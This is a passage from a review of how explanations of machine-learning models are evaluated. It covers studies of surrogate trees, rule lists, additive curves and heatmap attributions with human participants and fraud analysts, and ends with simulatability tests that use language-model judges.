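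The curves showed patterns far better than the trees did. Nine of the 12 people with five-feature curves noticed that demand peaks in the morning and again in the late afternoon, and several explained this by commuting. Nobody with a tree noticed the two peaks, and most readers of the larger tree described a single rise towards the afternoon and a fall at night. An additive surrogate shows the whole effect of the hour in one curve, whereas a tree spreads it over several splits that the reader has to combine. The curves also helped more people find an error in the data that made demand look low in spring and high in winter. Four people with five-feature curves found it, compared with one person with the tree.

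People also ranked the features more accurately with the curves. Nearly half of those with five-feature curves put all five features in the right order, and nobody with the larger tree did. The most common mistake was to swap the last two features, perhaps because the less important one appears higher up in the tree. But the task was to rank features by importance, which curves or attributions show more directly than a tree does.

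Scoring people on the surrogate alone can miss false beliefs about the network. The six people who read the linear model were the fastest, and five of them calculated the change exactly, but all six also said that demand rises with the hour. They had read the surrogate correctly, but a straight line cannot show the network's two peaks. The study evidently counted answers as correct if they matched the surrogate, so the percentages measure how readable each surrogate is.

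The five rules overlapped, so more than one could apply to the same hour, and nobody could use them to work out how the prediction would change. Two thirds of their readers still found the rush hour, because it appeared explicitly in some rules, such as one for 5 pm on working days.

### Trees and lists of rules

Bastani and colleagues also tested whether people could read the trees they extracted. They asked 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning about two models, the random forest that predicts diabetes risk and a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart. Neither model was a neural network, but people fit the same kind of surrogate to networks.

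For the diabetes model, each student answered five questions with a 31-node tree and five matching questions with a rule list, which is a chain of if-then-else statements. One question asked which group of patients a hospital should enrol in a stop-smoking programme to reduce diabetes. Students were more accurate with the tree (p = .02), although it was much larger than the list. This seems to be because each line of a rule list applies only if none of the earlier ones do. When a question required students to see that only the first three lines mattered for patients on arthritis medication, 65% answered correctly, compared with 91% for the matching question about the tree.

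For the controller, the researchers compared a 15-node tree with a decision set, a collection of separate if-then rules. Students did at least as well with the tree, but the difference was not significant.

The questions asked what was true "according to the decision tree", so the students' scores again measure how well they read the surrogate. Bastani and colleagues also checked whether the right answers about each surrogate were right about the model. The tree's answers agreed with the forest on all four diabetes questions that they could check, and the rule list's agreed on three. For the controller, every answer agreed. Tan and colleagues' linear model would have failed this kind of check. But seven questions are too few to show how often a surrogate's answers are also right about the model.

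The tree also showed that, among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the forest predicted lower risk for those with diagnoses such as a fungal nail infection. A physician who saw the tree knew of no medical link, but suggested that these patients had at least seen a doctor recently, who may have acted to reduce their risk. None of the features in that branch was among the forest's top 40 by relative influence, a global importance score. The pattern exists only within the subgroup. For example, abdominal pain has almost no correlation with high risk across all patients (+0.008), but a correlation of −0.098 in the subgroup. This is a real advantage over global scores, but SHAP values for individual patients in the subgroup, which the researchers did not compute, might also have shown the pattern.

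### How size affects reading

Larger surrogates are usually more faithful and harder to use. In Tan and colleagues' study, increasing a tree surrogate's depth from two to four reduced its error from 1.30 to 1.16, but raised the average time people took from 6.2 to 17.5 minutes and cut the share who could calculate a change from 100% to 25%. Enlarging the additive surrogate from two curves to five added only four and a half minutes, and slightly more people could calculate the change.

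Bin Rawshan and colleagues found no significant effect of size, but they compared only trees of depth two and three, and sets of three and six weights. These are all small enough to understand at a glance, so we can infer little from the result about a tree of depth six.

*Towards an Integrated Evaluation Framework for XAI* (Zhang, Hall and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment that explained a black-box system with surrogate trees of different depths. The deeper trees made the system's behaviour more interpretable to participants and increased their trust. A deeper tree takes more effort to read but contradicts the system less often, so a reader may understand the system better with it than with a shallower tree that keeps giving the wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues warn against assuming that interpretability always moves in one direction as fidelity increases.

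They also found that the trees improved people's performance even after people could no longer see them. This is compatible with the drop that Bin Rawshan and colleagues observed when they hid their trees, because people can do worse from memory than with a tree in view and still do better than if they had never seen it.

How easily people can use a surrogate depends on more than its number of lines. In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) gave people decision sets about the food and medicine of fictional aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They varied the length of the rules, the number of newly defined concepts and how often the same variable recurred. More complex rules mainly slowed people down, and new concepts did so more than repeated variables. Shortening a surrogate by inventing a term such as "high-risk profile"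 may therefore make it harder to use. The rules did not describe a network, so the experiment tested only how people read them.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked people to predict a linear model's price estimates for New York apartments. The model used either two features or eight, and only some people saw its weights. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model predicted its estimates best. But when the model was badly wrong about an unusual apartment, people who saw the weights corrected the mistake less than people who did not, apparently because the extra detail distracted them. The linear model was not a surrogate of another model, so this is evidence only about reading a small model.

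### Attributions and surrogates side by side

None of these experiments tested both SHAP values and a surrogate of the same network. The closest is a pilot of LIMEtree, which replaces LIME's linear model with a small tree fitted around one input. The tree covers several of the network's possible labels at once, while LIME explains each label separately. Eight people saw both kinds of explanation for an image classifier, in random order. The images contained three objects, such as a cat, a dog and a ball, and participants answered questions about how the presence of one object affected the network's confidence in another.

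People answered 25% more questions correctly with the tree than with LIME. They rated LIME as easy to use and the tree as difficult, another case where ease of use did not predict understanding. The pilot had eight participants, so its result is only a reason to run a larger study. Both explanations were local, so the pilot did not test whether a tree for the whole network would help people more than attributions do.

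Large research programmes have not filled the gap. In one programme, described by Zhang and colleagues, the American defence research agency DARPA explored 23 approaches to explanation in 11 user studies with about 12,700 participants. Most users liked the explanations, but many tasks were too easy for explanations to improve performance, and the programme did not systematically compare types of explanation.

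In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists work with either SHAP or an additive model, then surveyed 197 more. Many trusted the charts too readily, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. The additive model draws the same kind of curves as Tan and colleagues' surrogate, but it was the deployed model itself, and SHAP explained a different model. Any difference between the two groups could therefore come from the models as well as the explanations, so the study does not supply the missing comparison between SHAP and a surrogate.

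## Whether more faithful explanations produce better understanding and decisions

Without an experiment that tests SHAP values and a surrogate of the same network on people, researchers could still use computer measurements of faithfulness to choose between them if more faithful explanations reliably gave people a better understanding of the network. Baer and colleagues tested this assumption by showing people explanations that were wrong by a known amount.

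### Explanations with a known error

They drew curves of 200 points from a random walk and added a 30-point peak (class A) or valley (class B) anywhere on each curve. The random walk had peaks and valleys of similar size, so people could not easily find the planted one by eye. A heatmap over the curve marked the region on which an AI had supposedly based its classification. The heatmap showed where to look but not whether a peak or a valley was there, so it did not reveal the class.

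In the fully correct version, the heatmap marked the whole planted feature. For the other versions, the researchers shifted the marked region sideways until it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of the feature. At 70%, it covered 21 of the feature's 30 points and nine neighbouring points unrelated to the class. The heatmaps otherwise looked alike.

The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and analysis, recruited 200 people with at least a bachelor's degree, and randomly assigned each to one level of correctness. Participants predicted the AI's class for 20 curves with feedback and then for 20 more without it, a task on which random guessing would score 50%.

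| Correctness | People | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Could name the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 | 2 |

For each of five planned comparisons, the study tested whether accuracy fell and whether a fall of 10 percentage points or more (two extra mistakes in 20) could be ruled out.

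| Comparison | Fall in accuracy (points) | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% to 85% | 6.6 | −1.7 to 14.8 | Inconclusive |
| 100% to 70% | 14.6 | 7.0 to 22.2 | Accuracy fell |
| 100% to 55% | 16.5 | 9.0 to 24.0 | Accuracy fell |
| 85% to 70% | 8.1 | 1.9 to 14.2 | Accuracy fell |
| 70% to 55% | 1.9 | −3.2 to 7.0 | No fall of 10 points or more |

Baer and colleagues did not correct for making five comparisons, but all three established falls would survive even a strict correction. The inconclusive comparison, between the 100% and 85% versions, is the most awkward for practice because they think real explanation methods could plausibly differ by about as much as those versions did. The true fall between the two could be zero or nearly 15 points.

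### Signs of a threshold

Baer and colleagues interpret the results as showing a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70% correctness, below which explanations stop helping. One reason is that participants' accuracy hardly changed between 70% and 55%. Another is that high individual scores occurred only with fully correct explanations. In that condition, 23 of 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 test curves right, while many others stayed near chance. At 70% and 55%, nobody got more than 15 right. The errors seem to have reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, rather than making everybody slightly less accurate.

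The flat part of the pattern is weak evidence, though. At 70% correctness, people were only 4.4 points above chance, so a further fall of 10 points would have put them below chance. A straight line that falls by 3.8 points for every 10-point drop in correctness also passes within 2.4 points of all four averages, which is within sampling error. The data show that an explanation can lose most of its value while it is still mostly correct, but they can't distinguish a threshold from a steady decline towards chance.

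Even among the 51 people given fully correct explanations, only 14 could say afterwards that the AI looked for peaks and valleys. Twelve of those 14 were among the 23 high scorers. Of the other 11 high scorers, nine described the wrong pattern and two described none. These 11 may have learned to use the heatmap without understanding the rule, or they may have been unable to put the rule into words. Across all four groups, 23 people described only the heatmap, not the curve beneath it.

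People given poor explanations often did not notice that they had learned little. When explanations were fully correct, 59% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 40% at 70% correctness and 37% at 55%. Participants' ratings correlated weakly to moderately with their accuracy (0.28 to 0.43) when the explanations were fully correct, but usually had almost no correlation with it otherwise. Hase and Bansal had already found that ratings predict simulatability poorly. If this newer pattern holds, ratings are least informative when the explanation is wrong, which is when a warning would be most useful.

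The experiment involved no trained model. The "AI" always gave the planted class, and the researchers made the heatmaps from the planted feature, adding noise to make them resemble attributions. Every incorrect heatmap had a single block in slightly the wrong place, whereas a real method may scatter its errors over many features. Every group received some explanation, so the results can't show whether a 55% correct heatmap is useless or harmful. It is also unknown where SHAP or LIME would fall on this scale, because the scale measures overlap with a planted region, which real data do not have.

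For the same reason, the percentages do not apply to surrogates. A surrogate with 70% fidelity gives people a rule to use, but people given a 70% correct heatmap still have to discover the rule themselves, and most people in this experiment did not.

### Comparisons between heatmap methods

Earlier studies tested whether existing image attribution methods with better scores helped people more. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,150 people online. Participants studied pictures and a classifier's outputs for them, with or without heatmaps, and then predicted its outputs for new pictures shown without heatmaps. No participant saw heatmaps from more than one method, which avoids the practice effects possible in Hase and Bansal's design.

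How much heatmaps helped people predict a classifier's output depended on the task. For a classifier that distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, people without heatmaps predicted correctly 62.9% of the time by the last of three sessions, compared with 84.1% for people who had studied Grad-CAM maps. For a classifier of leaves from two plant families, SmoothGrad maps raised people's accuracy from 78.6% to 86.3%. None of the six methods helped significantly with a classifier that often confused two species of fox.

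Scores on the deletion test did not predict which methods helped. If anything, methods with better scores helped slightly less. Colin and colleagues considered two other explanations. On one task, simpler maps (those that compressed to smaller image files) were more useful. Across all three tasks, heatmaps helped less when the regions they highlighted looked alike in both classes. A heatmap can mark a fox's ear without showing whether the network responds to the ear's width or its shape, whereas on the husky task people only had to notice that the background mattered. This fits the time-series experiment, where people had difficulty with fully correct heatmaps and also had to work out what mattered inside the marked region. But the fox task differed from the others in more than visual similarity, so these three tasks can't establish that similarity was the cause.

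Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay people to judge whether a classifier's label for a picture was right. They compared each person's success with how well the heatmap overlapped a hand-drawn box around the object. The correlation was never above 0.22. This is weak evidence about faithfulness, because a heatmap can be faithful without matching the box.

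As a control, Nguyen and colleagues showed some participants maps from a program that marks the most conspicuous object without using the classifier. On a mixture of ordinary ImageNet pictures and pictures altered to fool the classifier, these participants were right 72.1% of the time, compared with 72.6% for those who saw Grad-CAM maps and 72.4% for those who saw only the classifier's confidence. Grad-CAM's information about the network therefore made no visible difference to accuracy. The researchers had also planned to test SHAP, but dropped it after a pilot because its maps were too noisy to be useful.

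In a third study, computer measures and human performance gave conflicting rankings of the explanation methods. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared LIME, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation. The analysis included 166 graduates in information or communication technology. Participants saw three pictures of a class with heatmaps, estimated how often the classifier was right about that class, and predicted which of six further pictures it would classify correctly.

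| Method | Deletion score (lower is better) | Insertion score (higher is better) | Average error in estimated accuracy | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.127 | 0.901 | 18.1 points | 37% |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.069 | 0.850 | 20.3 points | 39% |
| LIME | 0.128 | 0.874 | 21.3 points | 40% |

Guided backpropagation scored best on four of seven computational measures, but people estimated accuracy significantly better with Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation's maps also hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues scrambled the network's weights, so its high scores may reflect flaws in the measures. If so, people's poorer estimates with it are a better indication of its quality than the scores are. Trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the three groups.

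Kares and colleagues also checked whether faithfulness scores were related to people's estimates within each method. With LIME, people made better estimates when the maps had better deletion scores but worse estimates when the maps had better insertion scores, although both scores are supposed to measure faithfulness. The analysis covered only 12 image classes and did not account for some being easier to judge than others, so much of the apparent pattern could come from a few unusual classes.

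The methods in these comparisons always differed in more than faithfulness. Grad-CAM produces broad coloured patches, guided backpropagation fine outlines and LIME cut-out sections, so people may have responded to the look of a map instead of its accuracy. The differences in faithfulness were sometimes tiny, as between Grad-CAM and LIME on the deletion test. People can also recognise objects in photographs without help, which makes up for a bad heatmap. The missing correlations therefore do not prove that faithfulness is irrelevant, though they do show that a researcher cannot choose the most useful method for images by its deletion score. The time-series experiment, which changed only the position of the marked region, is better evidence that faithfulness matters.

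### Networks trained to be easier to explain

Another way to vary faithfulness is to keep the explanation method and change the network. Plumb, Al-Shedivat and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, added a penalty to the training of a network f:

total loss = average over training inputs x of [ prediction error at x + γ × R(f, x) ]

R is the mean squared error of a linear model fitted to the network's outputs at points drawn near x. A larger γ pushes the network to be almost linear around each input, so that LIME can describe it accurately. On housing data, the error of LIME's explanations on nearby inputs fell from 0.14 to 0.057, while the network's own prediction error hardly changed (0.14 and 0.15).

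They then asked people to raise a network's predicted house price to a target range. Participants could change one unnamed feature at a time by a fixed amount and received a new explanation after each step. The 54 people in the analysis needed 11.45 steps on average with an ordinary network and 8.00 with one trained to be explainable (p = .001). Twenty-eight found the second network's explanations more useful, 11 found the first network's more useful, and 15 had no preference.

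This result agrees with the fidelity measure, probably because participants were making small changes to the input, and fidelity here means predicting the output correctly after such changes. The deletion test, by contrast, measures how the output changes when pixels are blanked out, which has little to do with predicting the label of an intact photograph. A faithfulness score seems more likely to predict usefulness when it is measured on the kind of input that users will see.

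The study doesn't isolate faithfulness, however. The two networks computed different functions, and the second may have been easier to steer even without explanations, which Plumb and colleagues did not test. In their worked example, the second network's explanation also had fewer non-zero weights, which makes it easier to read. A simple program that followed only the explanations finished sooner with the second network too, so the gain did not depend on people finding the explanations more pleasant or convincing.

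### From predicting a model to deciding with it

Asking people to raise a predicted price tests whether they understand the network. Doctors and loan officers usually have a different task, which is to decide whether to follow a model's output that they can already see.

Suppose a model is right with probability p. Its user follows a share s of the correct recommendations and overrides a share r of the wrong ones. For a yes-or-no decision, the user's accuracy is

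p × s + (1 − p) × r

Someone who always follows the model has s = 1 and r = 0, and so scores p. An explanation helps a person beat the model only if it leads them to override enough wrong recommendations without rejecting too many correct ones. Knowing what the model will output does not help them do this unless they also know something about the right answer.

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, ran two experiments with the same pictures of meals. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of a meal's nutrients. Its explanations were either four similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's decision. In the other, 102 people judged the meals themselves, most with the AI's recommendation.

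| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI | 64% | 64% |
| Judging meals when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Judging meals when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The prediction task showed no difference between the explanations, but when people judged meals, those who saw similar meals noticed the AI's mistakes more often than those who saw a list of ingredients. People's opinions also didn't reliably indicate which explanation helped them more. Most people in the prediction task trusted and preferred the AI that showed similar meals, while most people judging meals trusted and preferred the one that listed ingredients, even though they caught fewer of its mistakes. Repeating both experiments gave the same main results.

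Buçinca and colleagues suggest that a prediction task forces people to study the explanation, whereas people making a decision can ignore it. In a small follow-up, 11 people judged meals while thinking aloud, and most preferred explanations that showed similar meals, as people had in the prediction task. This result fits the suggestion, since talking about an explanation also makes people pay attention to it.

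The two tasks conflict less than the paper's title implies. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two explanations in either task. By the formula, similar meals gave 0.75 × 0.78 + 0.25 × 0.63, or about 74%, and ingredients gave about 73%, because the explanation that helped people catch more mistakes also led them to reject slightly more good advice. The prediction task missed only the difference that appeared when the AI was wrong. Neither explanation was an attribution or a surrogate, so the experiment is evidence about the tests, not about whether to use attributions or surrogates.

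Explanations improved people's accuracy in this experiment. People judging meals were right 46% of the time without the AI, 68% with its recommendations alone and 74% with both recommendations and explanations. But anyone who accepted every recommendation would have been right 75% of the time.

### Fraud analysts

The best-known test of SHAP and LIME in real work took place at an online retailer whose analysts review suspicious payments. *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) tested three professional analysts on a sample in which half the payments were fraudulent, and reported that explanations raised their accuracy. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test with the same analysts and new payments in a more realistic setting. It used the actual fraud rate of 15%, let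 analysts refer difficult cases to a senior colleague, and collected 500 decisions for each condition. It compared LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter (an attribution method for tree-based models) with random and irrelevant explanations as controls.

They also replaced accuracy with a measure of lost revenue. For a payment of value v, wrongly blocking a genuine customer costs (β + δλ) × v. Here β is the chance of losing the sale, δ is the chance of losing the customer, and λ is the value of that customer's future purchases relative to this one. Approving a fraud costs α × v, where α includes later costs such as penalties from card companies. The measure, called percent dollar regret, is

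(cost of blocked genuine payments + cost of approved frauds) / (sum of (1 + λ) × v over all genuine payments)

An analyst who wrongly blocks one $1,000 order therefore loses as much as one who wrongly blocks ten $100 orders.

By this measure, none of the three methods improved on showing the analysts the model's score alone. Chen and Talwalkar, both members of the research team, conclude in *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) that existing explanation methods are not useful for decision-making. Three analysts are too few to support such a broad conclusion. The model was also a random forest, not a neural network, and most of the cases came from the middle range of risk scores, where the model was least certain. Because Amarasinghe and colleagues changed the fraud rate, the available choices and the measure at once, their study can't establish which change removed the benefit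 reported earlier.

The Shapley values that Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested in 2026 did not make reviewers' decisions more accurate either. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023), a follow-up to the fraud study, suggests one reason why explanations did not help. It scored how well the highlighted features matched those that analysts considered important. TreeInterpreter scored 2.21 for signs of fraud but only 1.28 for signs that a payment was legitimate, and LIME scored 2.05 and 1.22. Analysts explained that when a payment is legitimate, all its features matter about equally. A short list of top features therefore suits that judgement poorly, even if it describes the model accurately.

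### When explanations improve decisions

Some studies report benefits from explanations, but many of these benefits could have another cause. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe a study in which five anaesthetists judged the risk of low blood oxygen better with a model's predictions and SHAP explanations than without either. The study did not test the anaesthetists with the predictions alone, so the predictions may have caused the whole improvement.

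Explanations can also raise accuracy just by making people more likely to accept the AI's answer, right or wrong. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Bansal and colleagues found this in an earlier study of language tasks. Greater acceptance raises s and lowers r in the formula, which is a net gain if the model is usually right. A persuasive but unfaithful explanation could have the same effect.

Nguyen and colleagues found that heatmaps raised people's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures from 84.8% to as much as 88.8%, compared with 80.8% for the classifier alone. On dog breeds, which most participants knew little about, people with heatmaps did worse than the classifier alone. The results may differ because people need their own knowledge to recognise a mistake. Showing people three similar training pictures worked better than heatmaps on both tasks. *How explainable AI affects human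 performance* (2024), a systematic review, found that other kinds of explanation usually outperformed heatmaps. It also cites a study in which confidence scores, but not heatmaps, helped people agree with an AI more when it was more confident and less when it was less confident.

Information that does not explain the model can sometimes help people make better decisions than explanations do. Chen and Talwalkar describe a study based on a simplified version of assigning reviewers to scientific papers. Highlights from standard explanation methods made participants more confident but led to significantly worse choices than the model's scores alone. Participants chose best with highlights that the researchers designed for the task, which marked similar passages in the two documents being compared.

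Amarasinghe and colleagues argue that predicting a model's output is rarely anyone's real task, and that the ability to do so is probably neither necessary nor sufficient for good decisions. This is true of a fraud analyst who already has the score on screen. But predicting the output is close to the real task for a refused loan applicant, whose next application succeeds only if the network's output changes, and for an auditor who wants to know how the network treats cases that aren't in the files.

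Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, test an explanation separately for each use. They train a program to answer the same questions as a human participant, using the same input and explanation, and measure its accuracy on new cases. They tested three tasks: forward simulation, predicting whether an output rises when one feature increases, and detecting errors in a model's training data. Where the program did much better with one explanation than with another, people did too. The program's accuracy shows only whether an explanation contains the information that a task requires. It doesn't account for the habits or misunderstandings that stop people from using that information, so Chen and colleagues recommend using the program to choose which explanations to test on people, not to replace those tests.

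## Simulation tests for language models, with and without human judges

Chen and colleagues had to train a separate program for each task to stand in for a human participant. A language model can read an explanation as a person would and answer questions about it. Researchers now use language models as these stand-ins, mostly to test explanations of other language models.

The test has two versions. In one, a small *student* model learns to imitate the target model's answers, and researchers compare a student that also trains on the explanations with one that doesn't. In the other, a language model with written instructions and no further training acts as a *judge* and predicts the target's outputs. In both versions, as in Hase and Bansal's tests on people, the score is how much the explanations improve accuracy.

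ALMANACS, a benchmark that Mills, Su and colleagues published in 2023, used a language model as the predictor to compare many kinds of explanation. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, extended the approach to *concept-based* explanations, which describe a network by patterns in its internal activity instead of by its input features. For a network that guesses a person's profession from a biography, a concept might appear as a list of the words that activate it most. The test has three phases:

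1. In the initial phase, the judge reads a description of the task and, in some versions, a global explanation of which concepts matter for each class.
2. In the learning phase, it sees examples with the target's predictions and, in some versions, a local explanation of each prediction.
3. In the evaluation phase, it predicts the target's outputs for new texts. It gets no explanations here, to prevent leakage.

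The main advantage of using language models as judges is cost. Poché and colleagues ran 24,560 versions of their experiment for about $7. Three different judges ranked the explanation methods in nearly the same order. Local explanations didn't seem to help once the judge had a global one. But the explanations clearly helped the judge only when the researchers hid the names of the classes, so that "surgeon" became "Class_0".

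### Judges that bypass the explanation

The judge may not have needed the explanations because it could do the target's task itself. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, using four judges and a wider range of explanations, including LIME. In one control, the judge received only a task description and the class names, without any explanations or any of the target's predictions. It still matched the target more than 70% of the time on several datasets.

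The researchers had balanced the test inputs as Hase and Bansal did, so a judge that always gave the true answer would score only 50%. To score 70%, it must also reproduce at least 40% of the target's mistakes (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7). It could do so without knowing anything about the target if both models misread the same ambiguous texts, and balancing doesn't correct for this.

Other results suggest that the explanations had little influence. For a network that distinguishes dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described dentists with words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", while another offered "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against the class. The judge averaged 71.2% with either method's explanations. Telling the judge to simulate the target generally lowered its score. Explanations raised scores slightly with three of the four judges and lowered them with the fourth. The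 clearest gains came on texts labelled with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the judge did worse without explanations.

Poché and colleagues present the shortcut as a hypothesis, because small gains could also mean that the explanations contained little useful information. Their judges had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so stronger judges may behave differently.

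Hiding the class names creates another problem, because an explanation can then help the judge just by revealing them. Suppose the bank's network outputs "Class 0" or "Class 1", and an explanation reveals only that Class 0 means refusal. This doesn't explain how the network decides, but it lets the judge base its predictions on its own assessment of who should get a loan. The researchers built explanations in which every concept was just the name of a class, and these explanations scored higher than all the real concept methods. This result casts doubt on the gains in the ConSim experiments, which were clear only when the class names were hidden.

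The paper recommends several controls:

- include many inputs on which the target is wrong;
- compare every method with an explanation that only reveals the labels;
- use several judges and report each one's results separately;
- repeat the test enough times to estimate the size of the effect;
- choose unfamiliar or difficult tasks that the judge can't easily solve by itself.

### Attributions put into words

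Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used a judge to compare attributions with reasons that a model writes for itself. The targets were three small open models that answered questions about Wikipedia passages. A version of SHAP adapted to generated text scored the sentences and words of each passage, and a fixed template turned the highest scores into statements such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". The judge, GPT-5-mini, saw one question with the target's answer and had to predict the target's answer to another question about the same passage. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of exact matches over 1,204 pairs of questions:

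| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Sentence and most influential word | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Attribution rewritten by a language model | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Target's reason, written after its answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Target's step-by-step reasoning, written before its answer | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

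For Llama, the sentence with the highest score added 16.9 points, compared with 4.5 for randomly chosen sentences, so the attribution did select something useful. But the gain may come from information about the passage rather than about the model. According to the paper's main text, the judge sees the original input, but the printed prompts contain only the questions, the answer and the explanation. If the judge never saw the passage, a quoted sentence would help by supplying facts that only the target had seen.

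One of the paper's examples fits this reading. The target was asked when an "Office of Eastern Medicine" was founded and correctly declined to answer, because the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, founded in 1263. Without an explanation, the judge predicted "1890", which would be a strange guess if it had the passage. It predicted correctly when given the target's reasoning, which included the mismatch. Missing passages would also explain why single words were nearly useless, and why average gains grew from 13.8 to 16.9 points when the explanation quoted three sentences instead of one.

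Most of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning remained when the judge predicted the answers of models that hadn't written it. Llama's reasoning added 24.0 points when the judge predicted Llama's answers and an average of 18.2 points when it predicted the other two models' answers. So about three quarters of the gain could come from help with the task itself.

The attribution result also depended on the judge. With DeepSeek-R1 as the judge for Llama, the gain from the most influential sentence fell from 16.9 points to 3.9, while the gain from step-by-step reasoning fell only from 24.0 to 17.9. Hong and Roth then trained students to imitate the targets, with and without explanations as extra training data. Only step-by-step reasoning consistently improved the students. For attribution methods, gains with the judge correlated poorly with gains with the students, although each correlation was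 computed from only six pairs of numbers.

The experiment didn't include a surrogate model, so it can't show whether a tree or an additive model would have helped the judge more than attributions did.

### Self-explanations read by people and by models

Earlier in the year, the same researchers tested a model's own explanations on people as well as on judges in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026). They used yes-or-no questions that require some background reasoning, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. The predictor saw the target model's answer to one question and predicted its answer to an altered version, first without and then with the target's explanation. The researchers altered the questions in seven ways, for example by changing "all" to "some" or by reversing an assumption.

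Explanations from three target models raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5, a weaker judge, by about 30 percentage points on average, and that of GPT-4.1, a stronger judge, by about 15 points. The accuracy of 28 people who read GPT-4's explanations rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. The paper counts this as a benefit, but with about 700 answers in each round, a difference of up to 5 points could arise by chance if the answers were independent.

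The judges' gains are not comparable with the people's, because the scoring differed. People always had to choose yes or no, while judges could decline to guess, which counted as a mistake. The difference matters a great deal for the weaker judge. Averaged over the seven kinds of altered question, its results with GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
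| Questions on which it guessed | 52% | 85% |
| Accuracy when it guessed | 84% | 86% |
| Accuracy over all questions | 44% | 74% |
| Accuracy if it had tossed a coin instead of declining | 68% | 81% |

The explanations mainly made the judge guess more often. If it had tossed a coin instead of declining, its gain would have been about 13 points rather than 30. That is still more than people gained, but a judge forced to answer might have done better than chance even without explanations, which would reduce the gain further.

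The judge was also a poor model of the individual participants. Its yes-or-no predictions matched theirs on only 60% of questions without explanations and 59% with them, compared with 50% expected from random guessing. This experiment gives little reason to assume that a judge would rank explanation methods in the same order as people do, although it still could.

Participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, far more than their accuracy did. Chromik and colleagues had found a similar rise in confidence with SHAP values. Participants' comments suggest why explanations sometimes misled them. One explanation compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean the model would call police work dangerous. The comparison sounded relevant but did not determine the model's next answer. Explanations helped more when they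 stated a criterion that the model also applied to the altered question.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

Both experiments used questions from existing datasets. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, instead used real users' prompts and looked for unexpected behaviour in language models' responses. Their system, CHIVE, samples 30 responses to each prompt and flags such behaviour. An investigating model then edits the prompt in several ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

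In one case, Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong output range in 26 of 30 explanations of a function called randomNum(max, min). When the investigator renamed the parameters to a and b, the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30. A judge must estimate the probability that such an edit changes the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. The test includes only edits that changed the frequency by at least 50 points or at most 15, so the right answers are clear.

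This makes the test a form of counterfactual simulation in which the answers come from running the target. Karvonen and colleagues used it to assess three tools that describe a network's internal activity. An *activation oracle* answers questions about it, a *natural-language autoencoder* describes it in sentences, and a *sparse autoencoder* breaks it down into labelled features. The table gives each judge's AUC, here the percentage chance that it rates a random effective edit above a random ineffective one:

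| Judge | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81.9 | 81.0 | 81.2 | 80.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.3 | 78.4 | 65.4 | 74.6 |
| Opus 4.8 | 81.4 | 81.0 | 80.8 | 81.2 |

None of the tools improved any judge's predictions. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever stated that one caused the other. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions stated this for only 3 of 479 effective edits. A list of active concepts, like a SHAP value, can identify something important without showing what would happen if it changed.

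The researchers also trained two target models to explain their own behaviour, using the reports from CHIVE's investigations. Five judges, ranging from the small Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8, predicted the effects of edits with and without the targets' explanations. The explanations helped none of the judges before this training, but afterwards they improved the weak judges' predictions and made the strong judges' predictions worse.

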